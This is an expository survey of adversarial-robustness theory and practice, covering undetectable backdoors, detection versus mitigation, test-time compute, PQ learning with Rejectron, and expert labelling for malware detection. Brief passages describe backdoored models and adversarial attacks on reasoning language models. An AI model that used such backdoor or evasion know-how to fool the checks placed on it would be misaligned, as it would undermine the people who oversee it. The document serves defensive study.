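Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the backdoored tree may differ from the original on at most $2^{-60}$ of inputs. If the trigger follows a path of $a$ questions in the original and $b$ in the backdoored tree, then every input that matches the trigger on those questions gets the same two conflicting outputs. At least $2^{-(a+b)}$ of all inputs match, so $a+b$ must be at least 60, and one of the two paths must have at least 30 questions. Fewer than one random input in a million follows a path that long in the original, so the long path is almost certainly in the backdoored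 tree. Checking for a path this long takes no longer than running the tree once and needs no training examples.

Neither result carries over directly to evasion attacks. In the backdoor game, the attacker alters the model but can't choose the trigger, which is the reverse of an evasion attack. Also using cryptographic assumptions, Ball and colleagues argued in 2025 that for some language models, no efficient filter can reliably separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

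### Detecting an attack versus answering correctly

In their April 2025 paper, Gluch and Goldwasser compare detection with what they call mitigation, when all parties have limited computing power and the attacker may send any inputs. The defender trains a model $f$ and gives it to the attacker, who sends back a batch of inputs. In detection, the defender must flag the batch if $f$ gets more than a small share of it wrong. In mitigation, the defender may compute new answers and must flag the batch only if too many of those are wrong. Neither defence may flag natural batches often.

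For classification, they prove that a task has a defence by detection if and only if it has a defence by mitigation. To turn a detector into a mitigator, the defender can return $f$'s answers together with the detector's flag. To turn a mitigator into a detector, the defender can compare the mitigator's answers with $f$'s and flag the batch if they disagree on more than a fraction $4\epsilon$ of the inputs, where $\epsilon$ is here the permitted error rate. This works because each input has only one right answer, so two sets of mostly correct answers can't disagree often. The conversion makes the guarantees somewhat weaker (the error bound rises to $7\epsilon$, for example) but preserves running time and sample complexity.

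The equivalence between detectors and mitigators is weaker than the efficient version of Theorem 4 that Tramèr left as an open problem. Theorem 4 produces a classifier that never refuses to answer, whereas a mitigator may still flag a batch, so turning a detector into a mitigator is trivial. In the task with 1,000-bit messages, a fast detector exists, and so does a fast mitigator that flags altered messages, but neither recovers the label of an altered message, so the equivalence doesn't solve Tramèr's problem.

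Their main result concerns generative tasks, where one input can have many valid answers. They construct such a task where mitigation works but detection is impossible, given three cryptographic tools: signatures that nobody can forge, short proofs that anyone can check and that reveal only that a statement is true (zk-SNARKs), and encryption that allows computation on encrypted data (identity-based fully homomorphic encryption).

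Every input in this task has a level and comes with a proof of that level. A valid answer to an input at level $k$ is another input at level $k+\lfloor\sqrt{k}\rfloor$ or higher. Making a proof for level $k$ requires about $k$ different signatures, which come only from samples of the task, so a model trained on $K$ samples can't answer inputs much above level $K$.

The attacker starts with an easy question and keeps feeding the model its own answers until it fails, which takes roughly 200 rounds if $K$ is 10,000. The attacker then encrypts the question that the model couldn't answer. Half of all natural inputs are also encrypted, so the detector can't identify this one as unusually hard. A mitigator doesn't need to identify hard inputs, because it draws about $\sqrt{K}$ fresh samples, on the order of 100 here, and uses them to answer at a higher level. Comparing the mitigator's answer with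 the model's wouldn't help a detector, because two valid answers to the same question can differ.

Mitigation without detection also works in some less contrived cases. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2025) shows how to remove the effect of undetectable backdoors if the correct answers roughly follow a simple mathematical rule. *Backdoors in ML*, a set of lecture notes by Alam and Saalmann (2026), explains the idea with a calculator that sometimes gives wrong sums. A user can find $x+y$ safely by picking a random number $r$, asking for $(x+r)+(y-r)$, repeating this many times with new random numbers, and taking the most common result. This works because a dishonest manufacturer who sabotaged the sum $x+y$ can't also sabotage most of the random sums without making the calculator obviously bad.

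The same trick works for polynomials over a finite number system. If the right answers follow a polynomial of degree 2, the user can draw a random line through the input, query the model at three other points on the line, and fit a quadratic to the answers to calculate the right answer at the original input. Each of the three points is uniformly random on its own, so if the model errs on at most one ninth of all inputs, all three answers are right at least two thirds of the time. Repeating the procedure makes the result more reliable. But nobody has a comparable rule for which photographs show a cat, and Alam and Saalmann leave open whether natural language has any such structure.

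### Computing after the input arrives

Gluch and Goldwasser revised and retitled their paper in October 2026, with Struss as a new coauthor. The new title, *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, refers to the first version's conjecture that any task with an adversarial attack also has one that transfers to other models. In the new version, a transferable attack is a way of producing inputs that every defender below a given computing budget mostly gets wrong and can't distinguish from natural ones.

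Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss keep the generative task based on samples and add one based on computing time. Each question in the new task is the state of a long computation after some number of steps, and a valid answer is a sufficiently later state. The defender trains for $S$ steps. An attacker who queries the model about $\sqrt{S}$ times defeats a defender who must fix both the model and the detection rule in advance, but a defender who may keep computing after seeing the input can continue from the attacker's question for about $\sqrt{S}$ more steps and answer correctly. Ignoring smaller factors, a defender who trained for a trillion steps would need about a million more steps. The proof assumes that parallel processors can't substantially speed up the computation, that a proof of the computation's correctness can be updated step by step, and that the same kind of encryption exists as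 in the first version.

They show that this advantage disappears for classification, because the defender can build the later computation into the detection rule and flag inputs where its result disagrees with the published model. The resulting detector needs about as much computation as training and the later computation combined. They also prove that every classification task has either a defence or a transferable attack, whereas the generative task based on computing time has neither. The classification result involves a quadratic gap between computing budgets, and whether that gap is necessary remains open.

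Randomised smoothing shows how extra computation at test time can help an ordinary classifier. If the most common label has probability $p$ when one adds noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input, the smoothed classifier provably keeps its answer within an $\ell_2$ distance of

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. In practice, one has to estimate $p$ by classifying many noisy copies. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5 and all the copies get the same label. With 100 copies, one can be 99.9% confident that $p$ is at least 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.75. With 10,000 copies, the lower bound on $p$ rises to 0.9993 and the radius to 1.60. A hundred times as much computation roughly doubles the certified distance. The extra copies only prove robustness that the smoothed classifier already had, which fits Tramèr's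 view that computation is more likely to improve certificates than robustness itself.

Language models provide the best evidence that test-time computation improves robustness itself. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba and colleagues (2025) attacked two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, and let them reason for longer before answering. Even without adversarial training for these tasks, longer reasoning made the models harder to fool across various attacks. In many cases the attacks' success rate fell towards zero, though there were important exceptions.

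Later experiments showed that this benefit has limits. Wu and colleagues (2025) reported that longer reasoning makes a model less robust if the attacker can see the intermediate steps, since each step is another place where something harmful can appear. Among models that read both images and text, stronger safety instructions in the prompt reduced the success of gradient-based attacks only on models that had already had adversarial training. This suggests that test-time computation can add to existing robustness better than it can replace it, so adding a slow search to an otherwise fragile classifier may not help much.

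Attackers can also use more computation. In *Scaling Trends*, more attack computation reliably raised the success rate. Larger models were not consistently more robust unless they had another defence. In a spam-filtering test where the defender used its computation for adversarial training, the attacker gained at every model size when both sides doubled their computation. The defender might still eventually gain the advantage if increasing model size and adversarial training together keeps raising the amount of computation an attack needs.

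## Using unlabelled test inputs to decide what to reject

A defender who waits for the test inputs to arrive can use them, even without labels, to learn where an attacker has concentrated the attack. Goldwasser and colleagues use this evidence against an attacker who can change inputs by any amount.

The training inputs come from a distribution $P$ and the test inputs from a distribution $Q$. An attacker may have chosen $Q$, or the world may have changed since training. For example, a system trained on lung scans from before 2019 may miss signs of COVID-19. The inputs may change in any way, but the rule that gives the correct labels must stay the same, an assumption known as covariate shift. A filter for illegal images fits this assumption as long as the law stays the same and an image's legality depends only on its content.

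### Why a fixed classifier fails

An attacker can push the error rate on the test inputs to 100% by repeatedly sending one image that the classifier gets wrong, however rare errors are on ordinary images. The same attack works on a selective classifier, one that may abstain, if its designers decided what it would reject before seeing the test inputs.

The classifier must still be able to reject inputs. If every training input were the same photograph, nobody could guarantee correct labels for other photographs, so the classifier would have to reject them. In principle, a fixed classifier could be safe by rejecting every input whose label the training data do not determine. Whether this is practical depends on how many ordinary inputs it would reject.

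### Two examples on a line

Suppose the inputs are numbers, and the correct label is positive inside some interval and negative outside it. The learner is given the form of this rule but not the interval's endpoints.

Suppose the training data contain positives at 2, 3 and 4 and negatives at 0 and 6. Every number from 2 to 4 must be positive, and every number below 0 or above 6 must be negative. Only the gaps between 0 and 2 and between 4 and 6 are uncertain. If the learner rejects all inputs in those gaps, it makes no errors, even if the attacker sends 10,000 copies of 1.5. The gaps shrink as the training data grow. With 1,000 training inputs instead of five, the gaps would together contain about 0.4% of $P$ on average, so the learner would reject few ordinary inputs.

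Now suppose all the training inputs are negative, at 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. This happens when someone has to filter illegal images without any to train on. The positive interval contains no training input, so it lies inside a single gap, but it could be any gap. Rejecting every gap would prevent errors, but it would also reject practically every new input from $P$, since a new input almost never equals a training input. If a fixed rule accepts even one gap, the positive interval may lie there, and the attacker can then put all the test inputs in that interval.

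The learner can solve this problem by counting the test inputs in each gap. It rejects all the inputs in any gap that contains more than $k$ of them and labels the rest negative. Suppose $k$ is 2 and 20 test inputs arrive: one between 0 and 2, two between 2 and 4, fifteen between 4 and 6, and two between 6 and 8. The learner rejects the fifteen and labels the other five negative. At most two of those labels can be wrong, because the positive interval lies in only one gap. The fifteen rejected inputs may all be harmless, but the learner can't know that unless someone labels some of them.

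A larger $k$ allows more errors but rejects less. With 10,000 training inputs, 10,000 test inputs and $k=100$, at most 1% of the test inputs can be errors. At most 99 gaps can hold more than 100 test inputs each. An average gap contains about one ten-thousandth of $P$, so rejecting 99 gaps removes about 1% of $P$, or about 5.5% if the attacker picks the widest. With $n$ inputs of each kind, the maximum error rate is roughly $k/n$, and the fraction of $P$ rejected is roughly $1/k$ for gaps of average size. Both are $1/\sqrt{n}$ when $k=\sqrt{n}$.

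### What PQ learning requires

Goldwasser and colleagues turn this trade-off into a general definition. Let $f$ be the rule that gives the correct labels, $h$ the trained classifier, and $S$ the set of inputs on which the learner answers. The rejection rate on $P$ and the error rate on $Q$ are

$$\text{rej}_P=\Pr_{x\sim P}[x\notin S],\qquad \text{err}_Q=\Pr_{x\sim Q}[h(x)\neq f(x)\ \text{and}\ x\in S]$$

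The learner gets $n$ labelled inputs from $P$ and $n$ unlabelled inputs from $Q$. It PQ-learns a class $C$ of classifiers if, for every $P$, every $Q$ and every $f$ in $C$,

$$\Pr\big[\text{rej}_P+\text{err}_Q\le\epsilon\big]\ge 1-\delta$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a permitted rate, not a distance, and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure. The learner must meet any $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ above zero, and the number of examples and the running time may grow at most polynomially in $1/\epsilon$ and $1/\delta$.

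The error rate is a share of all test inputs, not just the accepted ones. If a learner accepts two of 100 test inputs and mislabels one of them, its error rate is 1%.

The system has to work on $Q$, but no learner can guarantee few rejections there, because $Q$ may have nothing in common with the training data. The limit on rejections therefore applies to $P$. Like the robust risk with detection, this limit still rules out a learner that rejects everything.

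A limit on $P$ also says something about $Q$:

$$\text{rej}_Q\le\text{rej}_P+\|P-Q\|_{TV}$$

The last term is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any set of inputs. If an attacker replaces a tenth of the inputs, this distance is at most 0.1, so the learner's rejection rate is at most $\text{rej}_P + 0.1$.

This bound can be very loose. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on 100 species of mushroom and used on ten, nine of them familiar and one new, with all species equally common within each set. The total variation distance is 0.91, although only the new species, a tenth of the test inputs, has to be rejected. A second bound is tighter here. If $Q$ gives each of a set of inputs at most $\Lambda$ times the probability that $P$ does, rejections of those inputs make up at most $\Lambda\,\text{rej}_P$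 of $Q$. Each familiar species is ten times as common in the test as in training, so if $\text{rej}_P$ is 0.5%, rejected mushrooms of familiar species make up at most 5% of the test inputs, and those of the new species at most 10%.

### How Rejectron chooses what to reject

*Rejectron* is an algorithm that PQ-learns any class with a finite VC dimension, the measure of a class's flexibility introduced with the backdoor game. It works as follows:

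1. Train a classifier $h$ from $C$ on the labelled training data.
2. Find a rival classifier $c$ in $C$ that agrees with $h$ on every training input but disagrees with it on as many of the accepted test inputs as possible.
3. If they disagree on no more than a share $\epsilon$ of the test inputs, stop.
4. Otherwise, reject every input on which $c$ and $h$ differ, and return to step 2.

When another classifier fits the training data as well as $h$ does, we cannot tell from that data which of them is right on the test inputs where they disagree. A few such inputs do little harm, but a large number could be an attack.

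Goldwasser and colleagues explain that ordinary training software can find the rival. The learner builds an artificial training set in which each accepted test input appears once, with the *opposite* of $h$'s label, and each training input appears $n+1$ times, with $h$'s label. Training on this set favors a classifier that disagrees with $h$ on the test inputs but agrees with it on the training inputs, because disagreeing on a single training input adds $n+1$ errors, while disagreeing on all $n$ test inputs removes at most $n$.

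When inputs lie on a line and all training inputs are negative, $h$ labels everything negative. The best rival labels an interval positive inside the gap with the most test inputs. Rejectron first rejects the part of that gap where the rival and $h$ disagree, then moves to the gap with the next most test inputs. It stops when no gap has more than $\epsilon n$ accepted test inputs, so the counting rule with $k=\epsilon n$ is essentially a special case of Rejectron.

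Few errors remain when Rejectron stops. The correct rule $f$ is in $C$ and agrees with $h$ on every training input, so Rejectron can always compare $h$ with it. If $h$ accepted but mislabelled more than a share $\epsilon$ of the test inputs, $f$ would disagree with $h$ on all of those, and Rejectron would not have stopped.

Rejectron never rejects a training input, and this limits how many fresh inputs from $P$ it is likely to reject. Each round rejects more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the test inputs, so there are $T<1/\epsilon$ rounds, and $h$ and $T$ rivals determine the rejected region. Suppose $2n$ inputs from $P$ are split at random into $n$ training inputs and $n$ fresh ones. A class of VC dimension $d$ can label $2n$ inputs in at most $(2n)^d$ ways, so there are at most $(2n)^{d(T+1)}$ possible rejected regions on these inputs. If a region contains $s$ of the $2n$ inputs, the chance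 that all $s$ fall in the fresh half is at most $2^{-s}$. For large enough $s$, this chance is small even when multiplied by the number of possible regions. The rejected region therefore probably contains few fresh inputs from $P$.

### URejectron, which needs no labels

In *URejectron*, the learner instead looks for *two* classifiers in $C$ that agree on all the training inputs but disagree on many test inputs. It then rejects the test inputs on which they disagree. The search uses no labels, so the result can be combined with a separately trained classifier, including one with more than two labels. The guarantee is nearly the same, because $h$ and $f$ are one of the pairs that URejectron considers.

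Ignoring the labels leads to unnecessary rejections. In the first example on the line, 2 and 3 are labelled positive, so 2.5 must be positive too. URejectron doesn't use those labels, so it can pair a short interval around 2.5 with an interval that contains neither 2.5 nor any training input. The two intervals agree on the training inputs and disagree at 2.5. If many test inputs lie there, URejectron rejects them all, while Rejectron accepts them. URejectron's search is also harder, because it has to optimise over pairs of classifiers.

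One classifier from $C$, trained to tell training inputs from test inputs and reject the latter, cannot always replace both algorithms, because $C$ may contain no classifier that separates the two kinds of input. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) gives an example with four points. Suppose each classifier in $C$ is a straight line through the origin, with one label on each side. The training inputs are $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, and the test inputs are those two plus $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. The learner cannot infer the labels of the two new points from the training labels, so it should reject them. But every line through the origin that misses the new points puts them on opposite sides, so no classifier in $C$ can separate both from the training inputs.

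### How many examples the guarantee needs

If the learner sees all the test inputs at once and only has to label those, the error rate and the rejection rate are each at most

$$\epsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n}+\frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Intervals have VC dimension 2, so with 10,000 inputs of each kind and $\delta=1\%$, both rates are at most 7.6%. Reaching 1% would take about 830,000 inputs of each kind. If the learner must also label future inputs from $Q$, the bound has the same form but larger constants.

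For very flexible classes, the guarantee requires too many examples to be practical. If $d$ is a million, the formula gives less than 100% only when $n$ exceeds about 53 million. Image classifiers often have millions of parameters and a VC dimension at least that large, while CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. The theorem therefore explains why the method should work, but it doesn't give a useful guarantee for a neural network.

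Up to logarithmic factors, the rates shrink as $\sqrt{d/n}$. In ordinary learning, where $P=Q$, errors shrink much faster, as $d/n$. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no learner can do better than $\sqrt{d/n}$ when $P$ and $Q$ differ.

Their proof uses a task in which the learner has no good option. For example, with $d=2$ and $n=10{,}000$, let $P$ be uniform over the whole numbers from 1 to 80,000 and $Q$ uniform over the first 400. Exactly two of those 400 numbers, chosen at random, are positive. The training data contain only about 47 of the 400, and the learner can't tell the other 353 apart. If it rejects them all, it rejects 0.44% of $P$. If it labels them all negative, it mislabels about 0.44% of $Q$ on average, and if it labels them all positive, it mislabels about 88%. More test inputs wouldn't help, because they come from the same 400 numbers whichever two are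 positive.

This lower limit changes with $d$ and $n$ in the same way as the guarantee, but the two differ in size. In the example, the unavoidable loss is under 0.5%, while the theorem allows a loss of up to 7.6% for the same $d$ and $n$.

A second lower bound applies when the attacker can choose the test inputs after seeing the ordinary inputs they will replace. With $m$ test inputs, the loss is at least of order $\sqrt{d/\min(m,n)}$, so a large training set can't make up for a small batch of test inputs.

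### An attacker who knows everything

The adaptive attacks on detectors worked because the detector was fixed and the attacker could keep searching until an input passed. Here the attacker has to move first:

1. The learner trains $h$.
2. Nature draws $n$ ordinary test inputs from $P$.
3. The attacker, who knows the training data, the correct rule, $h$, the ordinary test inputs and the learner's code, replaces as many of those inputs as they like with anything they like.
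4. The learner sees the resulting batch and decides what to reject.

Rejectron uses no randomness or secrets, so the attacker can work out exactly how it will respond to any batch. The guarantee still holds, because it covers every possible batch at once. Errors make up at most a share $\epsilon^*$ of the batch. The learner rejects at most a share $\epsilon^*$ of the original inputs from $P$, which limits how many legitimate inputs the attacker can get rejected. Unlike the cryptographic results on detection, this guarantee doesn't assume a limit on the attacker's computing power.

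It still permits some errors. At an error rate of 7.6%, an attacker could get up to 763 mislabelled inputs into a batch of 10,000. That limit would hinder an advertiser who wants to flood a platform with copies of one picture, but not someone who needs to get a single malicious file past a filter.

The learner also has to wait for a batch. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a platform that must classify images immediately could run the check once a day, send the rejected images to human inspectors and remove any offensive ones late. A hospital could benefit from learning that a group of recent scans was unusual, even after it had acted on them.

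### When no classifier is perfect

The proofs above assume that some classifier in $C$ is always right. If the best one is slightly wrong, the guarantee gets much worse.

Rejectron can still be used when the training labels contain random mistakes, provided each input's probability of being mislabelled is at most some fixed limit below one half. The learner first trains a classifier on a large extra set of these noisy examples, uses it to correct the labels of the original $n$, and then runs Rejectron. The extra set has to grow roughly with $n^2$, so this approach needs much more data.

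In the harder case, the mistakes need not be random. The learner knows only that some classifier in $C$ has an error rate of at most $\eta$ on both the training and the test distribution. No learner can then guarantee a total of errors and rejections below $\sqrt{\eta/8}$, which is 5% when $\eta$ is 2%.

An example from the proof shows why a small error rate can lead to a much larger loss. Suppose ten special inputs each make up 1% of the training distribution $P$, and all ten have negative training labels. One of these labels is wrong, but nothing shows which. The best classifier in $C$ labels all ten correctly, so it disagrees with only 1% of the training labels. The attacker then sends only these ten inputs. A learner that rejects all ten rejects 10% of $P$, and one that labels them all negative gets 10% of $Q$ wrong. If the learner rejects some and labels the rest negative, its rejection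 rate on $P$ and error rate on $Q$ still add up to 10% on average. The loss is ten times the original error because the attacker concentrates the test inputs where the training labels are least reliable.

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove an upper bound for Rejectron in this setting. Even with unlimited data, the bound allows an error rate of $2\sqrt{2\eta}+2\eta$ and a rejection rate of $4\sqrt{2\eta}$. These rates grow in the same way as the lower bound, but when $\eta$ is 2% they are 44% and 80%, which is a very weak guarantee. Rejectron also needs to know $\eta$ in advance here to decide how heavily to weight the training inputs.

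### Tests on handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified URejectron on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters. They trained two classifiers on 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters (a, d, e, h, l, n, r and t). A random forest, which combines many decision trees, mislabelled 3.6% of new images from $P$, and a small neural network mislabelled 1.3%.

They then built two test sets, one adversarial and one natural, of 48,000 images each. Half of each set was ordinary lower-case letters. To fill the rest of the adversarial set, they imitated a spammer by taking the first image that the classifier got wrong for each of eight letters and making 3,000 copies of it, changing one pixel in each copy by at most 4 of its 256 levels. They filled the rest of the natural set with capital versions of the same eight letters, which should get the same labels as the lower-case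 ones.

The simplified URejectron ran only one round. It trained a model to distinguish training images from test images, instead of searching for a pair of classifiers, and rejected the images that looked most like test images. Goldwasser and colleagues plotted the results for every threshold and found that a suitable threshold gave few rejections on $P$ and few errors among the accepted test images. They concluded that the simple method was enough for these two problems.

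For comparison, Goldwasser and colleagues ran SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns when to abstain without using the test inputs. It did very well on the natural set, where it rejected 46% of the images, almost all of them capitals, they reported, and had an error rate of 0.81%. On the adversarial set, it rejected 24% and had an error rate of 76.78%.

That last figure is hard to reconcile with the description of the test. The spammer's copies made up half of the set, so even if SelectiveNet had accepted all of them, they would have been at most 66% of the accepted images. SelectiveNet made too few errors on ordinary letters to explain the difference. The error rate may refer to a different set of images. The main conclusion doesn't depend on this figure, because any selective classifier that accepts one error will accept its near-identical copies too.

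The experiment is a fairly easy test for URejectron, because thousands of almost identical images are about as conspicuous as an attack can be, and the spammer didn't try to make them harder to distinguish from ordinary letters. The theorem covers attackers who do try, but it doesn't apply to the simplified version of the algorithm used here. Montasser's *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) adds an experiment in which a classifier trained on the digits 0 to 5 must classify digits from 0 to 9 as even or odd.

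Rejecting every capital letter does no harm, but the same method could reject pictures of a particular group of people. Commercial systems that guess gender from photographs have been highly inaccurate on dark-skinned faces, probably because their training data contained mostly light-skinned ones. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against using PQ learning in such cases because it would reject some groups far more often than others. They recommend collecting more representative training data, even at greater expense, or not using machine learning for the task.

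*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) is motivated mainly by Rejectron but uses the idea to test whether a change in the inputs is harmful.

### What PQ learning costs in computing time

Rejectron is efficient only if it can search for rivals efficiently. The artificial training set has deliberately reversed labels, so there may be no classifier in $C$ that fits them all. The learner therefore has to find the classifier with the fewest errors under arbitrary label noise, a problem called agnostic learning. Even for halfspaces, a simple class of classifiers that divide the inputs with a flat boundary, minimizing the errors exactly is NP-hard, which means that there is probably no efficient method for it.

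Kalai and Kanade prove that PQ learning needs something weaker, called reliable learning. A positive reliable learner must almost never label a negative input positive. It may miss positive inputs, but not many more than the best classifier in $C$ that has no false positives. A full reliable learner can also do this with the labels exchanged. Kalai and Kanade show that a class is PQ-learnable in polynomial time exactly when it is reliably learnable in polynomial time.

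To turn a reliable learner into a PQ learner, they use an algorithm called *Slice-and-Dice*:

1. Train a classifier $c$ on the labelled training data.
2. Slice the inputs into those that $c$ labels negative and those that it labels positive.
3. In the negative slice, mix training inputs, with their correct labels, and test inputs, all labelled positive. Train a positive reliable learner on the mixture.
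4. Reject the inputs in this slice that the new classifier labels positive. Repeat on the remaining inputs until a round would reject almost nothing more.
5. Do the same in the positive slice, with the labels exchanged.

The correct rule $f$ again guarantees progress. In the negative slice, $f$ labels positive exactly the inputs that $c$ gets wrong. It makes no false positives on the mixture, because the training inputs have their correct labels and the test inputs are all labelled positive. So as long as $c$ gets many accepted test inputs wrong, the reliable learner must find a substantial region to reject. That region contains few of the training inputs that $c$ labelled correctly, because the learner makes almost no false positives.

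Slicing also solves the problem with the four points. If $c$ labels $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ positive and the other two negative, each slice has one old point and one new one, which a line through the origin can separate.

Conversely, a PQ learner can be used for reliable learning, which means learning from noisy data with few false positives. The PQ learner takes the negative examples as its labelled training data and the positive examples as its unlabelled test inputs. The final classifier labels an input positive if the PQ learner labels it positive or rejects it. False positives are rare because a PQ learner rejects few inputs that resemble its training data.

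This equivalence implies that PQ learning is at least as hard as ordinary learning from correct labels and no harder than agnostic learning. Kalai and Kanade give evidence that its difficulty lies strictly between the two.

Parities suggest that learning with rejection is easier than agnostic learning. Each input is a string of bits, and its label is 1 if certain unknown positions contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Suppose 110 has label 1 and 011 has label 0. The string with a 1 wherever these two differ is 101, and it must have label 1 because their labels differ. The learner can label every string it can build this way from the training inputs and reject the rest, such as 100. It makes no errors and, with enough training data, rejects few strings from $P$. It doesn't need to see the test inputs in advance. Agnostic learning must also handle noisy labels, but nobody knows an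 efficient way to learn parities from noisy labels, and some cryptographic systems depend on this problem being hard.

The case of conjunctions suggests that PQ learning is harder than ordinary learning. A conjunction is a rule that is true when all the bits in a certain set are 1, and it is easy to learn from correct labels. But an efficient PQ learner for conjunctions would also give an efficient way to learn DNF formulas, which has been an open problem since 1984. A DNF formula is true when at least one of several conjunctions is true, so none of those conjunctions has false positives. If there are ten of them, at least one covers at least a tenth of the positive inputs. A reliable learner could find a rule nearly that good, and standard methods could combine many such rules into an accurate classifier.

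Kalai and Kanade expect Slice-and-Dice to be easy to use with ordinary software, for example by weighting false positives very heavily in training, but they report no experiments. Later theoretical work tries to avoid assuming a learning procedure. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) presents what it describes as the first complete algorithms whose running time stays manageable as the inputs get longer for PQ learning of basic classes such as halfspaces. In exchange, its definition fixes the distribution of the training inputs, whereas the original allows any $P$.

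## What labels on test inputs add and what they cost

Unlabelled test inputs can show a learner where an attack might be, but not whether there is one. In the earlier example on a line with no positive training inputs, the counting rule rejected fifteen test inputs between 4 and 6 because the positive interval might lie there. Suppose someone labels one of the fifteen, the number 5. If the label is positive, the whole positive interval must lie between 4 and 6, so the learner knows that every input outside that gap is negative. If the label is negative, the other fourteen inputs remain in doubt, unless they are all copies of 5, in which case they are negative too.

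Operators can use labels on test inputs to audit a system, review suspicious inputs or retrain the classifier. In an audit, they label a random sample of inputs to estimate the error rate on the rest. This is ordinary statistical sampling and isn't specific to adversarial examples. Goldwasser and colleagues mention labelling a sample of test inputs only to point out that it isn't always possible.

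In a review, people judge the inputs that a detector has flagged, as Goldwasser and colleagues suggest for the images their method rejects. In 2011, Sculley and colleagues described a similar practice at Google, which combined automatic detection with human reviewers to find deceptive advertisements. Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues say in *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (2015) that the Google account leaves out how many reviewers the company needed and how much each additional one helped.

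Retraining adds the newly labelled inputs to the training data. In active learning, the system picks which inputs people should label. Nissim and colleagues tried this on malware in 2014. For adversarial examples more generally, Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that every defence should come with a way to update it quickly from attacks seen in use.

### What a given number of labels finds

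If 100 of a million inputs are attacks, a detector that catches 90% of attacks and raises false alarms on 1% of harmless inputs flags 90 attacks and 9,999 harmless inputs. Reviewers then have 10,089 inputs to label, fewer than 1% of which are attacks. At one minute per input, labeling takes 168 hours, or nearly two hours for each attack found. Reviewers never see the ten attacks that the detector missed, so they can't tell from the flagged inputs how many got through.

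A random audit of 3,000 inputs needs fewer labels but will probably miss all 100 attacks. Each attack has a 99.7% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that all 100 are left out is $0.997^{100}$, or about 74%. If the auditors find no errors, the operator can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 0.1%, which could still mean up to about 1,000 errors in a million inputs. To have a 95% chance of including at least one attack, the audit would need about 29,500 inputs, nearly three times as many as the detector flagged.

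If reviewers have time for only 3,000 labels, they would probably find far more attacks by labeling flagged inputs. A random 3,000 of the 10,089 flagged inputs would contain about 27 attacks, compared with an average of 0.3 in the audit.

This advantage depends on the detector, and an attacker who knows the detector may get all 100 attacks past it. Reviewers would then label about 10,000 harmless inputs without finding an attack. The random audit would be no worse than before, because the attacker can't influence which inputs are drawn. The audit also works well against attackers who rely on volume. If someone sends the same misclassified picture 10,000 times, the copies make up 1% of a million inputs, and an audit of 3,000 would contain about 30 of them. An operator who reviews flagged inputs therefore has good reason to audit some of the accepted ones too.

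Real filters can be much less selective than the one in this example. Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues mention MAST, a system that detects 95% of Android malware but sends 13% of harmless apps for resource-intensive analysis. In a million inputs, that would mean about 130,000 false alarms.

The balance changes if attacks are common. If 10% of the million inputs were malicious, the detector with 1% false alarms would flag 99,000 inputs, and ten out of every eleven flagged inputs would be malicious. Researchers build many Android datasets with about this share of malware, so expert labelling should look much better on them than it would against rare attacks.

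### Malware detection with a quota of expert labels

Malware detectors become less accurate with time, because malware authors change their programs to avoid detection and harmless software changes too. Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023), in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, trained a classifier on one year of apps and saw its F1 score fall from 0.99 to 0.76 after six months. (F1 combines the share of malware that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.)

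Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues tested how much a few expert reviews a day could help. They used 1.1 million program files that people had submitted to VirusTotal, a website that runs files through dozens of antivirus scanners, between January 2012 and June 2014. They trained a detector on the first year of files, then retrained it every week for 18 months and tested each version on the following week's files. For training, the system labelled a file malicious if the scanners agreed that it was or if the detector's score was high enough. It sent the highest-scoring remaining files to a reviewer and treated the rest as harmless.

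At a false positive rate of 0.5%, the detector caught 72% of malware without reviews, 77% with ten reviews a day and 89% with 80 a day, which was about 7% of the average daily number of files. The whole collection was only about 1% of VirusTotal's submissions, and Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues warn that a larger pool of training data may need more reviews to give the full benefit.

The experiment simulated expert review by labeling each file from antivirus scanner results at least eight months after the file first appeared. A file counted as malicious if four of the 32 scanners detected it. The 89% figure therefore depends on the assumption that an expert can determine within a week what the scanners will show much later.

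Chen, Ding and Wagner also used later VirusTotal results in place of labels from human analysts. They trained a first classifier on apps from 2012, then used their method to select 50 to 400 apps a month for labelling, and tested the classifier on each following month until the end of 2018. Their method learns to place similar apps close together, and it selects apps whose predicted label differs from the labels of their nearest labelled neighbours.

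*Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (Minnei, Manca and colleagues, 2026) compared eight ways of choosing files on both Windows and Android data. The figures below are for BADGE, one of the best, which selects files whose classification is uncertain and that differ from one another.

| Test | No new labels | Small quota | Large quota | All files labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
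| Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues, program files | 72% | 77% (10 a day) | 89% (80 a day) | 91% |
| Chen, Ding and Wagner, Android | 62% | 85% (50 a month) | 92% (400 a month) | not given |
| Minnei and colleagues, Windows | 57% | 69% (1% of files) | 85% (10% of files) | 87% |
| Minnei and colleagues, Android | 72% | 74% (1% of files) | 81% (10% of files) | 83% |

*Share of malware caught.*

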